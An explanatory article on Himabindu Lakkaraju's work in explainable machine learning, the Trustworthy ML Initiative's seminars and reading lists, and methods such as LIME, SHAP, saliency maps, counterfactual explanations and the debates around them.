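# Himabindu Lakkaraju, the Trustworthy ML Initiative and the teaching of explainable machine learning

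## Who Lakkaraju is and what it means to explain a prediction

Himabindu Lakkaraju is a computer scientist at Harvard University who works on explaining and checking the decisions of machine learning models. These programs learn from past examples to make predictions about new cases. Banks, hospitals and courts can use such predictions when they decide on a loan, a treatment or bail, but the staff who act on a prediction and the people it affects cannot always see what it is based on.

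Lakkaraju earned a master's degree at the Indian Institute of Science, spent two years at IBM Research and then went to Stanford, where she completed a PhD in computer science in 2018. Her work there included research on bail decisions and a method for building classifiers from readable if-then rules. She came to Harvard as a postdoctoral fellow in November 2018 and became an assistant professor in January 2020. Her main post is at Harvard Business School, and the engineering school's page *Hima Lakkaraju* lists her as an affiliate in computer science. She also leads a research group called AI4LIFE. Her home page lists her interests as the interpretability, fairness, privacy, robustness and reasoning of AI models, including large language models.

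Her three efforts to build the field started within about two years of each other. The Harvard course on explainable AI dates from 2019. In October 2020, Lakkaraju, Hooker and colleagues launched the Trustworthy ML Initiative (TrustML), whose seminars began on 29 October. Trustworthy machine learning covers research on making models explainable, fair, private, causally sound and robust as well as accurate. Lakkaraju, Adebayo and Singh (2020) gave the tutorial *Explaining Machine Learning Predictions* on 7 December 2020 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

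### Readable models and explanations after the fact

Some models need no separate explanation. A doctor can read five if-then rules and see why a patient was placed in the high-risk group, and a small decision tree or a scoring formula with few terms is just as easy to follow. Researchers call such models inherently interpretable. A reader cannot follow a deep neural network with millions of parameters in this way, or a random forest, which combines the outputs of perhaps a thousand decision trees. Outsiders also cannot read a simple model if its owner keeps it secret. In all these cases, one can still apply a separate method to the finished model to get a description of how it behaves, called a post hoc explanation.

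A post hoc explanation can misdescribe a model because it is a separate, simpler object that has to match the model, a risk that inherently interpretable models avoid. In their slides, Lakkaraju, Adebayo and Singh define an explanation as an interpretable description of the model's behaviour, and say it should be both faithful to the model and understandable to the user. These requirements conflict. A list of every parameter in a network would be perfectly faithful but useless to a loan applicant, while a one-line summary is easy to understand but probably wrong somewhere. The three advise building an interpretable model wherever one is accurate enough for the job and using post hoc explanations otherwise. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, among others, disputes that fallback.

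Post hoc explanations also differ in how much they cover. A global explanation describes the whole model. The slides give the example of a set of rules approximating a model that predicts illness. The rules use colds and coughs for men, but for women they depend on whether the patient's ID number exceeds 200. A regulator who saw that would refuse the model. A local explanation covers one prediction by describing how the model behaves in a small neighbourhood around that input, which is what a rejected applicant or a doctor with one patient needs.

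The reasons for using local explanations are largely practical. A complex model's full behaviour may be too complicated for any short description, but a simple description can approximate it around a single case, just as a curve looks nearly straight over a short enough stretch. However, a feature that decides one prediction may hardly matter for the model as a whole, and the reverse also happens, so a reassuring local explanation is weak evidence about the next case.

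### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, is a procedure based on the idea of the short straight stretch. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it; Singh is the Sameer Singh who later taught the tutorial. The method first recodes the input as parts that a person can recognise and a computer can switch on or off. These are words in a text, or "super-pixels" (connected patches of similar pixels) in a photograph. Five steps follow.

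1. Sample near the input. LIME switches off random subsets of the parts, greying out patches of the photograph, say, until it has some thousands of altered copies.
2. Query the model. Each copy goes through the black box, and LIME records the output. In the tutorial's example a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.21 of showing a Labrador, and gives three altered copies 0.92, 0.001 and 0.34.
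3. Weight by distance. Copies that resemble the original count for more than copies with most of their parts missing.
4. Fit a simple model. LIME fits a weighted linear regression that predicts the recorded outputs from which parts were on, using only a handful of parts.
5. Read it off. A part with a large positive weight pushed the prediction towards the class in question, and a part with a negative weight pushed against it.

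In symbols, the explanation is the simple model $g$ that attains

$$\min_{g \in G}\;\Bigl[\;\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 \;+\; \Omega(g)\Bigr].$$

Here $f$ is the black box, $x$ the input, and $g$ a candidate from a family $G$ of simple models. Each altered copy appears as both the actual input $z$ and its list of on-off switches $z'$. The weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ from the original grows, and $\sigma$ sets how fast. The sum measures how badly the simple model imitates the black box near $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. For words and patches, Ribeiro and colleagues set this penalty to zero for up to $K$ non-zero weights and to infinity for more.

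Since LIME needs only the model's outputs, it works on any classifier, including one available only through a company's interface. On a laptop in 2016, explaining a prediction from a random forest with 1,000 trees took under three seconds, but explaining one from Google's Inception image network took around ten minutes.

To test whether the simple model tracks the complicated one, Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used at most ten features for any prediction, so they knew which features LIME should find. On two collections of product reviews, LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of the features that mattered. That is a good result, but the test favoured LIME because the classifiers were sparse logistic regressions and decision trees, which suit a short weighted list. If the black box is highly non-linear even close to the input, no linear model will be faithful to it. The choice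 of parts also limits what LIME can explain. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no patch accounts for the label, because the tone covers the whole image. The user also has to choose how to alter the input, how to measure distance and how wide the neighbourhood should be. The tutorial's slides call LIME customizable, "maybe to a fault", which is a reasonable worry because different settings can give different explanations of the same prediction.

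In the best-known demonstration of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies using 20 photographs, picked by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. Ten of the students said they trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible basis for its predictions. After they saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted patches of snow, three trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow.

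Ribeiro and colleagues built in the fault on purpose to see whether people would catch it, but the line "We've built a great snow detector" on the tutorial's slide makes it sound like an accident that LIME revealed. The sample was small, as they acknowledge, and the same students looked at the same pictures twice. The second look may therefore account for part of the increase from 12 to 25, although the increase is large.

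A less famous example from the same paper is in some ways better, because nobody planted the error. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94 per cent of posts held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. On separately collected web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3 per cent, not far above chance. Removing many such words before training lowered accuracy on the held-back posts to 88.6 per cent but raised it on the web pages to 69.0 per cent, so anyone choosing between the two versions by test accuracy would have picked the worse one.

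### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME's weights come from a regression whose settings someone had to choose. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) asked whether any way of scoring features is the right one, and used game theory to answer. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players when the players are worth more or less together than apart. Their method, SHAP, treats features as the players and the prediction as the winnings.

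Suppose a model estimates the chance that an applicant will repay a loan. With no information about the applicant, it gives 0.5, the average over all applicants. It gives 0.7 with income alone, 0.6 with debt alone, and 0.9 with both. How much of the rise from 0.5 to 0.9 is due to income depends on which feature is added first, so the Shapley value averages income's contribution over every order.

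| Order of revealing | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |
| Debt, then income | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Income gets 0.25 and debt gets 0.15, which add up to the full rise of 0.4. On its own, income adds 0.2 and debt adds 0.1. The remaining 0.1 appears when the model has both features, and the averaging splits it equally between them.

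For a set $F$ of features, with $v(S)$ standing for the model's output when it knows only the features in $S$, the value for feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The term in brackets is what the feature adds to a given group, and the fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly that group comes before the feature. With two features, both fractions are one half, which gives the values in the table.

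Lundberg and Lee showed that, once the way to represent missing features is fixed, this is the only way to give each feature an additive score that meets three conditions. The scores and the starting value must add up to the prediction. An absent feature must score zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score must not fall. LIME also gives additive scores, but with its usual settings it breaks the first condition, the third or both. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights would make it meet all three. Their Kernel SHAP is a regression like LIME's, but it gives the most weight to copies with nearly all or nearly none of their parts switched on, whereas LIME gives more weight only to copies close to the original.

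The uniqueness result does not specify how to evaluate a model when some features are unknown. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP defines $v(S)$ as the average prediction given the known features, and in practice the software often estimates that average as if the features were independent. For the loan model, this can mean pairing the applicant's debt with incomes that people with such a debt rarely have, so the scores depend partly on the model's predictions for unrealistic applicants. Computing the scores exactly is also difficult because the number of subsets doubles with each added feature and passes a million at twenty. Most uses of SHAP on larger models therefore rely on approximations.

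### Gradients and saliency maps

A SHAP score is the part of a prediction attributed to one feature. Even in a linear model, it can differ from how much the prediction would move if that feature changed a little. If the output is $\sum_j w_j x_j + b$ and the features are independent, Lundberg and Lee give the score of feature $j$ as $w_j(x_j - E[x_j])$, its weight times its difference from its average. An applicant with exactly average income therefore gets a score of zero for income, though each extra unit of income would still move the output by $w_j$.

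That sensitivity, $w_j$, is the gradient. In a neural network it varies from input to input, and backpropagation, the procedure also used to train the network, can compute it for every pixel of an image at once. Unlike LIME, this requires access to the network's internals. The result has one number per input value, so it can be drawn as a picture that is bright where a small change would most affect the score for, say, "junco bird". Simonyan and colleagues presented such pictures as class saliency maps in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013).

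The plain gradient has two known weaknesses. The first is noise, because the slope can change sharply between almost identical images, which makes the map speckled. The second is saturation, which *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes as a feature having a strong effect overall but a small slope at the point in question. Suppose a score rises with a feature until the feature reaches 1, then stays flat. When the feature is at 2, the gradient is zero and the map is dark there, even though removing the feature would reduce the score to zero.

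SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in *SmoothGrad* (2017), deals with the speckle by adding random noise to the image many times over, computing a map for each noisy copy and averaging:

$$\frac{M(x+\epsilon_1) + M(x+\epsilon_2) + \dots + M(x+\epsilon_n)}{n}.$$

$M(x)$ is the plain gradient map of the image $x$, and each $\epsilon$ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise. Averaging largely cancels the fluctuations and keeps the steady part, though the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that it makes the attribution slightly less local. Averaging helps less reliably against saturation. In the example above, small amounts of noise around 2 never reach the slope below 1, so the average is still zero. Integrated gradients, another method in the tutorial, adds up the gradients along a path from a blank baseline to the input. The path from 0 to 2 crosses the slope,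 so this method credits the feature with its full effect.

Smilkov and colleagues also found that smoothing made the maps of other gradient methods more visually coherent, and so easier to read. Viewers hope to see a clean outline of a bird, but a separate test is needed to find out whether the network's prediction depended on that outline.

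## The Trustworthy ML Initiative: seminars, symposia and reading lists

The Trustworthy ML Initiative was announced in October 2020 in an email that described three problems: researchers could not keep up with the volume of new work, early-career researchers struggled to get theirs noticed, and newcomers had no guide to where to start in the mass of earlier papers. The initiative's four goals were to make basic resources easy to find, give early-career researchers a platform, encourage debate about the latest work, and build a community of researchers and practitioners. None of the goals had a numerical target or a deadline, so it is hard to judge whether the initiative met them.

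Lakkaraju was one of several founders. Eight others signed the email with her as organizers and advisors: Sara Hooker of Google Brain, Sarah Tan of Facebook, Subho Majumdar of AT&T Labs Research, Chhavi Yadav and Kamalika Chaudhuri of the University of California, San Diego, Jaydeep Borkar of Pune University, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University and Kush Varshney of IBM Research.

### The seminar series

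The Trustworthy ML Initiative's main activity in its first year was an online seminar every two weeks, starting on 29 October 2020. Anyone could register to join on Zoom, and most sessions also went out live on YouTube. The initiative's recordings page lists 24 sessions, three of which have no recording. The sessions divide by main subject as follows, though some placements are judgement calls.

| Main subject | Sessions | Speakers |
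|---|---|---|
| Fairness and inclusion | 6 | Irene Chen and Biswas; Howard; Wu; Heidari; Rose; Koyejo |
| Robustness to attacks and changing data | 5 | Liang; Pin-Yu Chen; Cintas; D'Amour; Sagawa and Piratla |
| Explanation | 4 | Wortman Vaughan; Kumar and Ghorbani; Venkatasubramanian; Rudin |
| Use in medicine and industry | 4 | Lipton; Heller and a colleague; Zitnik; two speakers on industry practice |
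| Privacy | 2 | Kamath; Carlini |
| Causality | 2 | Magliacane; Huang and Puli |
| Mixed | 1 | Santurkar on how models decide; Farias on privacy |

Explanation, Lakkaraju's own subject, took up only about a sixth of the programme. Percy Liang of Stanford opened the series with methods for keeping a model accurate when the data change, and Nicholas Carlini of Google Brain closed it by showing that an outsider can extract individual training examples from a language model. Alexander D'Amour, also of Google Brain, explained that one training procedure can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in use, a problem that bears on every other subject in the table.

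The launch email also invited students to give "Rising Star" talks. Five of the 24 sessions paired two early-career researchers. Four of these ten speakers came from MIT or Stanford, and the others included researchers from the Federal University of Ceará in Brazil, the Indian Institute of Science and IIT Bombay.

### The case against Shapley values

In the twelfth session, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, then at the University of Utah, questioned the reasoning behind SHAP. Lundberg and Lee had proved that only one way of scoring features meets the conditions they set. Venkatasubramanian asked whether those conditions match what people need from an explanation.

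Much of the talk's argument comes from *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), a paper he wrote with his doctoral student Lizzie Kumar and two others. The paper starts from a question the proof leaves open: how to fill in the features withheld from a model. The conditional approach, SHAP's stated definition, uses values that tend to accompany those of the remaining features. The interventional approach, the usual shortcut in SHAP's software, draws values from the whole population. The two give the same scores when the features are independent, but features in real data seldom are. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two approaches a catch-22.

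The conditional approach can give credit to a feature that the model never uses, because it correlates with one that the model does use. It also makes the scores depend on the data's layout. In the loan model from the previous section, income scored 0.25 and debt 0.15. If the bank's file records the same debt twice, in two currencies, the predictions don't change. But income now comes after at least one record of the debt in two thirds of the possible orders instead of half, and its score under the formulas of Kumar and colleagues rises to about 0.27. Each record of the debt gets about 0.07, so debt as a whole falls from 0.15 to 0.13. If one of the two columns were a protected characteristic and the other a perfect stand-in for it, two fairness audits of the same model could report different figures.

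The interventional approach never credits a feature the model doesn't use, but it runs the model on unrealistic inputs, like the loan applicants with mismatched debt and income. Some of these inputs are impossible. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a feature that is the product of two others. Similarly, if a medical model takes height, weight and body mass index, the method would pair one patient's height and weight with another patient's index. Kumar and colleagues note that Lakkaraju co-authored an attack that exploits these artificial inputs. A model can discriminate on realistic inputs but not on the artificial ones, and its SHAP scores won't reveal the discrimination.

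Independent features would remove both of these problems but not a third. Shapley values split a prediction into a sum, but many models are not additive. If a model multiplies its features together, and the features are independent with an average of zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output. For example, if the inputs are 1 and 10, the prediction is 10 and each feature scores 5.

A follow-up paper at NeurIPS 2021, which fits the second piece of work in Venkatasubramanian's abstract, has a more troubling case. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, in *Shapley Residuals*, imagine a university that admits an applicant when

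$$f(g,d) = g + d - 2dg$$

is above zero. Here $g$ is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and $d$ is 1 or −1 depending on the department. A woman who applies to department 1 gets $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$ and a rejection. A man who applies to the same department gets $-1 + 1 + 2 = 2$ and a place. Yet her SHAP score for gender is zero. Revealing her gender first raises the expected output by 1, revealing it after the department lowers it by 1, and the average hides both effects. The score for department is zero for the same reason.

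Kumar and colleagues propose reporting a second quantity, the Shapley residual, beside each score. It measures how much a feature's contribution varies with which other features the model already has. The residual is zero when the feature adds the same amount to every group of other features, and a large value means that the score alone is misleading. A residual has a separate entry for each way of adding a feature to a group, and the number of entries grows exponentially with the number of features, so in practice they report only its overall size.

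They also doubt that the scores help people act. Suppose a person's result is $2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the population. The result peaks at $x = 1$, so any change from there lowers it. But someone at $x = 1$ has a large positive Shapley value of 2, and might conclude that raising $x$ would improve the result. The 2020 paper cites research in which data scientists misread SHAP output and still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use.

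### The reply, and where the dispute stands

Lundberg and Lee responded within months, with two co-authors, in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020). They argue that having two approaches is not a flaw, because each suits a different purpose. A rejected applicant wants to know about the bank's model, so the right approach is the interventional one, which gives explanations that are true to the model. The conditional approach is right for a biologist who wants to know which genes matter and cares little about any particular model, because that explanation should be true to the data.

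They tested both claims. For loans, they trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, an online lender, to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset up to ten of them to the average in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. For genes, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, picked 40 of the genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended only on those. When they explained a sparse linear model of this response, the conditional ranking found more of the 40.

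The loan result was close to guaranteed. In a linear model, a feature's interventional score is exactly the change in output from resetting that feature to its average, which is also what the test measured. The gene result is more informative, though Chen and colleagues found a faster way to get much the same result. A different linear model, which itself spreads weight across correlated genes, took seconds to fit, while the conditional scores took six hours to compute. Both experiments used linear models, in which features do not interact, so the reply addresses the choice between the two approaches but not the multiplication and admissions examples.

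Other researchers reject the idea that the choice depends on purpose. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum had already argued on causal grounds that the interventional approach is correct in general. In their view, SHAP's software was right to treat features as independent, and its stated theory was wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts their view with that of Aas, Jullum and Løland, who prefer the conditional approach for risk management because the interventional approach can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated features.

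More recent criticism returns to SHAP's use of averages. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two on-off features that outputs 1 whenever feature 1 is on. When feature 1 is off, the output is 1.5 or −0.5, depending on feature 2. If both are on, feature 1 alone determines the prediction, yet SHAP gives it a score of 0 and gives feature 2 a score of 0.25. SHAP could be defended on the grounds that its scores explain the difference between this prediction and the average, 0.75, rather than what guarantees the prediction. That defence is fair, but few people who read a bar chart of SHAP scores are likely to have the distinction in mind. Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but apply it to a logical test of whether a group of features is enough to fix the prediction.

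Despite this, the method is still in use, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes Shapley values as the de facto standard for tabular data. To encourage debate, which was one of its goals, the initiative gave a critic of a popular method an hour to speak and a permanent recording, but neither Lundberg nor Lee spoke in the series.

### Panels, reading groups and symposia

The other events dealt more with careers and community than with methods. On 21 November 2020, Lakkaraju and Aditya Grover of Facebook held a panel on applying for a PhD in machine learning. The Trustworthy ML Initiative described the panel as a way to lower barriers to entry. Five professors, including Sameer Singh, discussed how to choose departments and what makes an application succeed. They also discussed PhD places outside computer science departments, which applicants without well-connected advisers may never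 hear about.

In October 2021 the Trustworthy ML Initiative marked its first anniversary with an "un-symposium" run jointly with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Dietterich and Varshney joined Danielle Belgrave of DeepMind on a panel about research across disciplines. Speakers from Facebook, Amazon and the open research group EleutherAI then took part in a town hall on why companies find trustworthy machine learning hard to apply. The afternoon was for meeting people, with icebreaker games and five discussion rooms.

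In 2022 the Trustworthy ML Initiative replaced its lectures with nine reading groups and two mentorship events, according to its *thursday series* page. In most of the reading groups an author of the paper joined the discussion, and five of the nine dealt with causality. Lakkaraju moderated both mentorship events, a panel on tenure-track careers and a conversation with Cynthia Rudin. The organizers recorded the mentorship events but not the reading groups, so the site has only summaries of the technical discussions.

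The symposium of 27 October 2022 addressed large pre-trained models, which the seminars had barely covered. Hooker, by then at Cohere For AI, chaired a panel on trustworthy machine learning "in a Time of Large Pre-trained Models", with speakers from Hugging Face, Google Brain, ETH Zurich and Meta. In a research discussion, Majumdar asked whether bug bounties, payments to outsiders who find faults, were the future of the field. Five young researchers also gave ten-minute talks. Harsh Raj of Delhi Technical University spoke on measuring the reliability of large language models by whether their answers stay consistent in meaning. Tessa Han of Harvard spoke on how to choose between post hoc explanations, a practical problem when LIME and SHAP give different results.

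### The reading list

The reading list most directly addresses the complaint that newcomers lack a guide. The Trustworthy ML Initiative divides it into an introductory tier of tutorials, courses, textbooks and overview articles, and an advanced tier of research papers. The introductory tier has a general section and one each on explainability, fairness, adversarial machine learning (attacks on models and defences against them), privacy and causality. Lakkaraju's Harvard course is the only course listed under explainability.

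The list represents opposing views. The advanced tier includes the papers that introduced LIME and SHAP, as well as the paper by Kumar and colleagues and the attack on both methods that Lakkaraju co-authored. The introductory tier includes Rudin's article against explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions. The general part includes "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 paper in which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others described research problems related to accidents in machine learning systems. It is the only entry with AI safety in its title, alongside many articles on fairness and privacy.

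The reading list's main weakness is now its age. The newest dated entries are from 2020, and none of the entries deal with large language models. At the 2022 symposium the organizers previewed a new community resources board. A separate site, Trustworthy ML Resources' *fundamentals*, has a list described as "regularly updated", but its entries are almost identical to those in the old introductory tier. The original list is still a sound guide to the ideas of the 2010s, since the definitions of fairness and differential privacy still hold, but newcomers need other sources for anything later.

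### Present state and evidence of effect

The October 2022 symposium is the newest dated event on the Trustworthy ML Initiative's site. In June 2026 the home page still had the launch text, including the words "we are launching". Someone had revised the page since the launch, though, because it lists Cohere For AI and Splunk, where Hooker and Majumdar worked by the time of the symposium. No announcement of a closure has turned up. The *contact us* page lists a mailing list, a YouTube channel and a Twitter account, and activity there might not appear on the site.

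Some other groups called "TrustML" are not continuations of the initiative, so a search for the name in 2025 can make the initiative look more active than it is. RIKEN-AIP's *TrustML Young Scientist Seminar #1* (2022) belongs to a Japanese series that began in January 2022, and TrustML YSS lists the series' talks for 2025. The University of British Columbia also has a TrustML group, which held a workshop in March 2025 (UBC, 2025).

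There is little evidence of what the initiative achieved. It has published no attendance figures or participant surveys, though its Zoom sessions in 2022 had room for 100 people. About three years after Jenn Wortman Vaughan's talk was broadcast, *trustml seminar*, an unofficial video mirror, showed 867 plays of the recording. This is the only viewing figure found.

Even a full record of participants' later careers would be weak evidence of the initiative's effect. At least five of the ten early-career speakers already held fellowships from Google or Apple when they spoke, so others had recognized them before TrustML did. Chirag Agarwal helped with the PhD panel in 2020 and hosted the social sessions at both symposia. By November 2025 he was at the University of Virginia, where he gave the talk announced in UVa AIML Seminar's *TrustworthyAI in the Era of Frontier Models* (2025). He has stayed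 in the field the initiative wanted to build, but he was already working at Harvard when he helped with the panel.

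## The NeurIPS 2020 tutorial on explaining predictions

Lakkaraju gave the live tutorial on 7 December 2020 with Adebayo, then at MIT, and Singh, then at the University of California, Irvine. They held a question session two days later. In 2021 Lakkaraju and colleagues repeated the tutorial at the AAAI and CPAIOR conferences.

The 308 slides are divided into five parts. The longest surveys methods, starting with LIME, SHAP and saliency maps, then moving to counterfactual explanations and summaries of whole models. The part on data types explains why a method that suits photographs may not suit other inputs. Gradients mean little for a table with a categorical column such as occupation, and a sentence may stop making sense when LIME removes some of its words. The last three parts cover how to evaluate explanations, where they fail and what researchers should work on next.

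### Interpretable models or explained black boxes

Before presenting any methods, Lakkaraju and colleagues advise using an interpretable model if it is accurate enough, with the words "DO IT!" and a reference to Cynthia Rudin. They defend post hoc explanation when a complex model is more accurate, or when the user has only someone else's proprietary model and too little data to train a new one.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, doubts that the first kind of case is common. When the data are tables with meaningful columns, Rudin argues, simple and complex models usually perform about equally well. The main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors. An algorithm that searches for short rule lists found one with three rules,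 using data from Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who is

- male and aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three priors.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Broward County data, its rates of true and false positives are similar to those of COMPAS. The longer questionnaire also gives clerks more chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of 130-entry questionnaires will contain at least one error.

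Credit scoring gave a similar result. In a 2018 contest run by the company FICO, entrants had to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. A team that included Rudin entered an interpretable model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the two kinds of model on that data.

Rudin also objects to the explanations themselves. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the user cannot tell which one. Even full agreement would not prove that the explanation uses the same features as the model. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal record correlate with race, so COMPAS could produce the same pattern without using race directly.

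The evidence that interpretable models can match black boxes in accuracy is strong for tabular data and weaker elsewhere. Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters more for images and speech. Rudin's group has built image networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of training pictures, and these are about as accurate as the black boxes they are based on. They are only partly interpretable, because a viewer can see which two heads the network matched but not why it matched them. Rudin also argues more generally that data which allow many equally good models probably allow a simple one too, but presents this as a theory still to be confirmed.

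The tutorial's defence of explaining proprietary models is weaker than it looks. LIME and SHAP have to query the model, and Rudin notes outsiders may be unable to do this when a company keeps it secret. The documentation of COMPAS suggests the model would be readable if its owner published it, so the obstacle there is commercial. Rudin suggests a legal ban on black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs as well. Until such a law exists, an outside auditor has little choice but to approximate the model, and ProPublica's analysis shows why the result needs careful wording.

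In practice the two positions are fairly close. Lakkaraju and colleagues would choose an interpretable model that is merely adequate, while Rudin's ban on black boxes applies only if an interpretable model performs as well, so the tutorial is stricter on this point. However, the tutorial's advice doesn't oblige anyone to try building an interpretable model. Rudin's milder proposal would, because it requires organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

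### Counterfactual explanations and recourse

A rejected loan applicant may care less about how a model works than about what to do next. A counterfactual explanation states which features would have to change, and by how much, to reverse the prediction. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed that companies give these explanations to the people they make decisions about. A company could do this without disclosing its model, and recipients could use the explanation to understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. The tutorial concentrates on the last use, called recourse.

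Suppose a bank approves a loan if

$$2 \times \text{income} - 3 \times \text{debt} \geq 60,$$

with both amounts in thousands. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10 scores 80 − 30 = 50, which is 10 short. Raising income by 5 would close the gap, and so would cutting debt by 3.33. Both statements are true, and a system that reports only the nearest change has to choose between them.

Measured in thousands, the change in debt is nearer. But incomes usually vary more than debts, so an extra thousand of income may be a smaller step. Wachter and colleagues therefore divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of people's values from the middle value:

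$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}.$$

Here $x$ is the applicant, $x'$ is the altered applicant, and $k$ indexes the features. If the deviation is 20 for income and 4 for debt, the order reverses.

| How distance is measured | Income up by 5 | Debt down by 3.33 | Nearer change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In thousands | 5 | 3.33 | Debt |
| Divided by deviations of 20 and 4 | 0.25 | 0.83 | Income |

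The answer switches when income's deviation is 1.5 times that of debt. Straight-line distance, again measured in thousands, gives a third answer because it favours small changes to both. The applicant would earn 1.54 thousand more and owe 2.31 thousand less.

For a neural network there is no such simple sum, so a computer searches for the $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x'),$$

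where $f$ is the model and $y'$ the desired output. The first term penalises missing the target, and the search raises $\lambda$ until the output is close enough. This version needs the model's gradients, so an outsider with only the predictions cannot run it.

Wachter and colleagues tested counterfactual explanations on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For each of five students, they looked for the smallest change to these inputs that would produce an average prediction. With unscaled distance, one student's grade average had to go from 2.7 to 8.4, far outside the normal range. With scaled distance, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose from 18.3 to 34.9 instead. For both black students, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions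 depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race was irrelevant.

Nobody can act on advice to change race, so Lakkaraju and colleagues next cover methods that consider only changes a person can make. These can still fail when features affect each other. In one example, an applicant follows the advice to reduce a debt from $3,250 to $1,000. This takes a year, and the bank then refuses the loan because the applicant is a year older. A method with a causal graph, a map of which features influence which, can account for such effects, but somebody has to supply at least part of the graph.

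Rudin thinks counterfactuals are not enough for high-stakes decisions. The best advice is whatever change is easiest for the applicant, but the lender doesn't know whether that is saving money or finding a better-paid job, and the applicant may not know until they try. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several different counterfactuals. This partly answers the objection because applicants can choose among them, but it doesn't help those who can't manage any of the options.

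### Rule summaries of a whole model

A regulator judging how a model treats thousands of people cannot practically read an explanation for each person. MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations), which Lakkaraju developed with others, summarises a model in two layers of if-then rules. The outer rules define groups, such as patients who smoke and do not exercise, and the inner rules give the model's predictions within each group. The user can choose which features define the groups. An optimisation procedure then looks for a short set of rules whose predictions rarely differ from the model's and in which two rules rarely apply to the same person.

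*Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets* (2020), which introduced a rival method, tests how well MUSE imitates a neural network. MUSE's rules matched the network on 88.2 per cent of cases in Adult and 86.5 per cent in Compas, both standard datasets. They disagreed with the network in roughly one case in eight, which is the kind of error rate Rudin objects to. These errors matter less to a regulator looking for broad patterns than to a defendant who wants the reason for one decision. Another drawback, according to *Incremental XAI* (2024), is that the rules for different groups may use different features, which makes the groups harder to compare.

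Lakkaraju has also worked on summaries of recourse in the same two-layer form. A regulator can use these to check whether applicants of one race or gender have to change more than others to get a loan.

### Do saliency maps depend on the model?

One way to evaluate a saliency map is to delete the pixels it marks as important and measure how far the predicted probability falls. But a photograph with missing pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so the deletion itself may cause the fall. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests the maps without altering the photograph. It replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and redraws the map at each stage. If a map reflects what the network has learned, it should change a great deal.

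Plain gradient maps did change, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while computing the gradient, produced almost the same picture even when every weight was random. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers, although the pattern of positive and negative values had disappeared.

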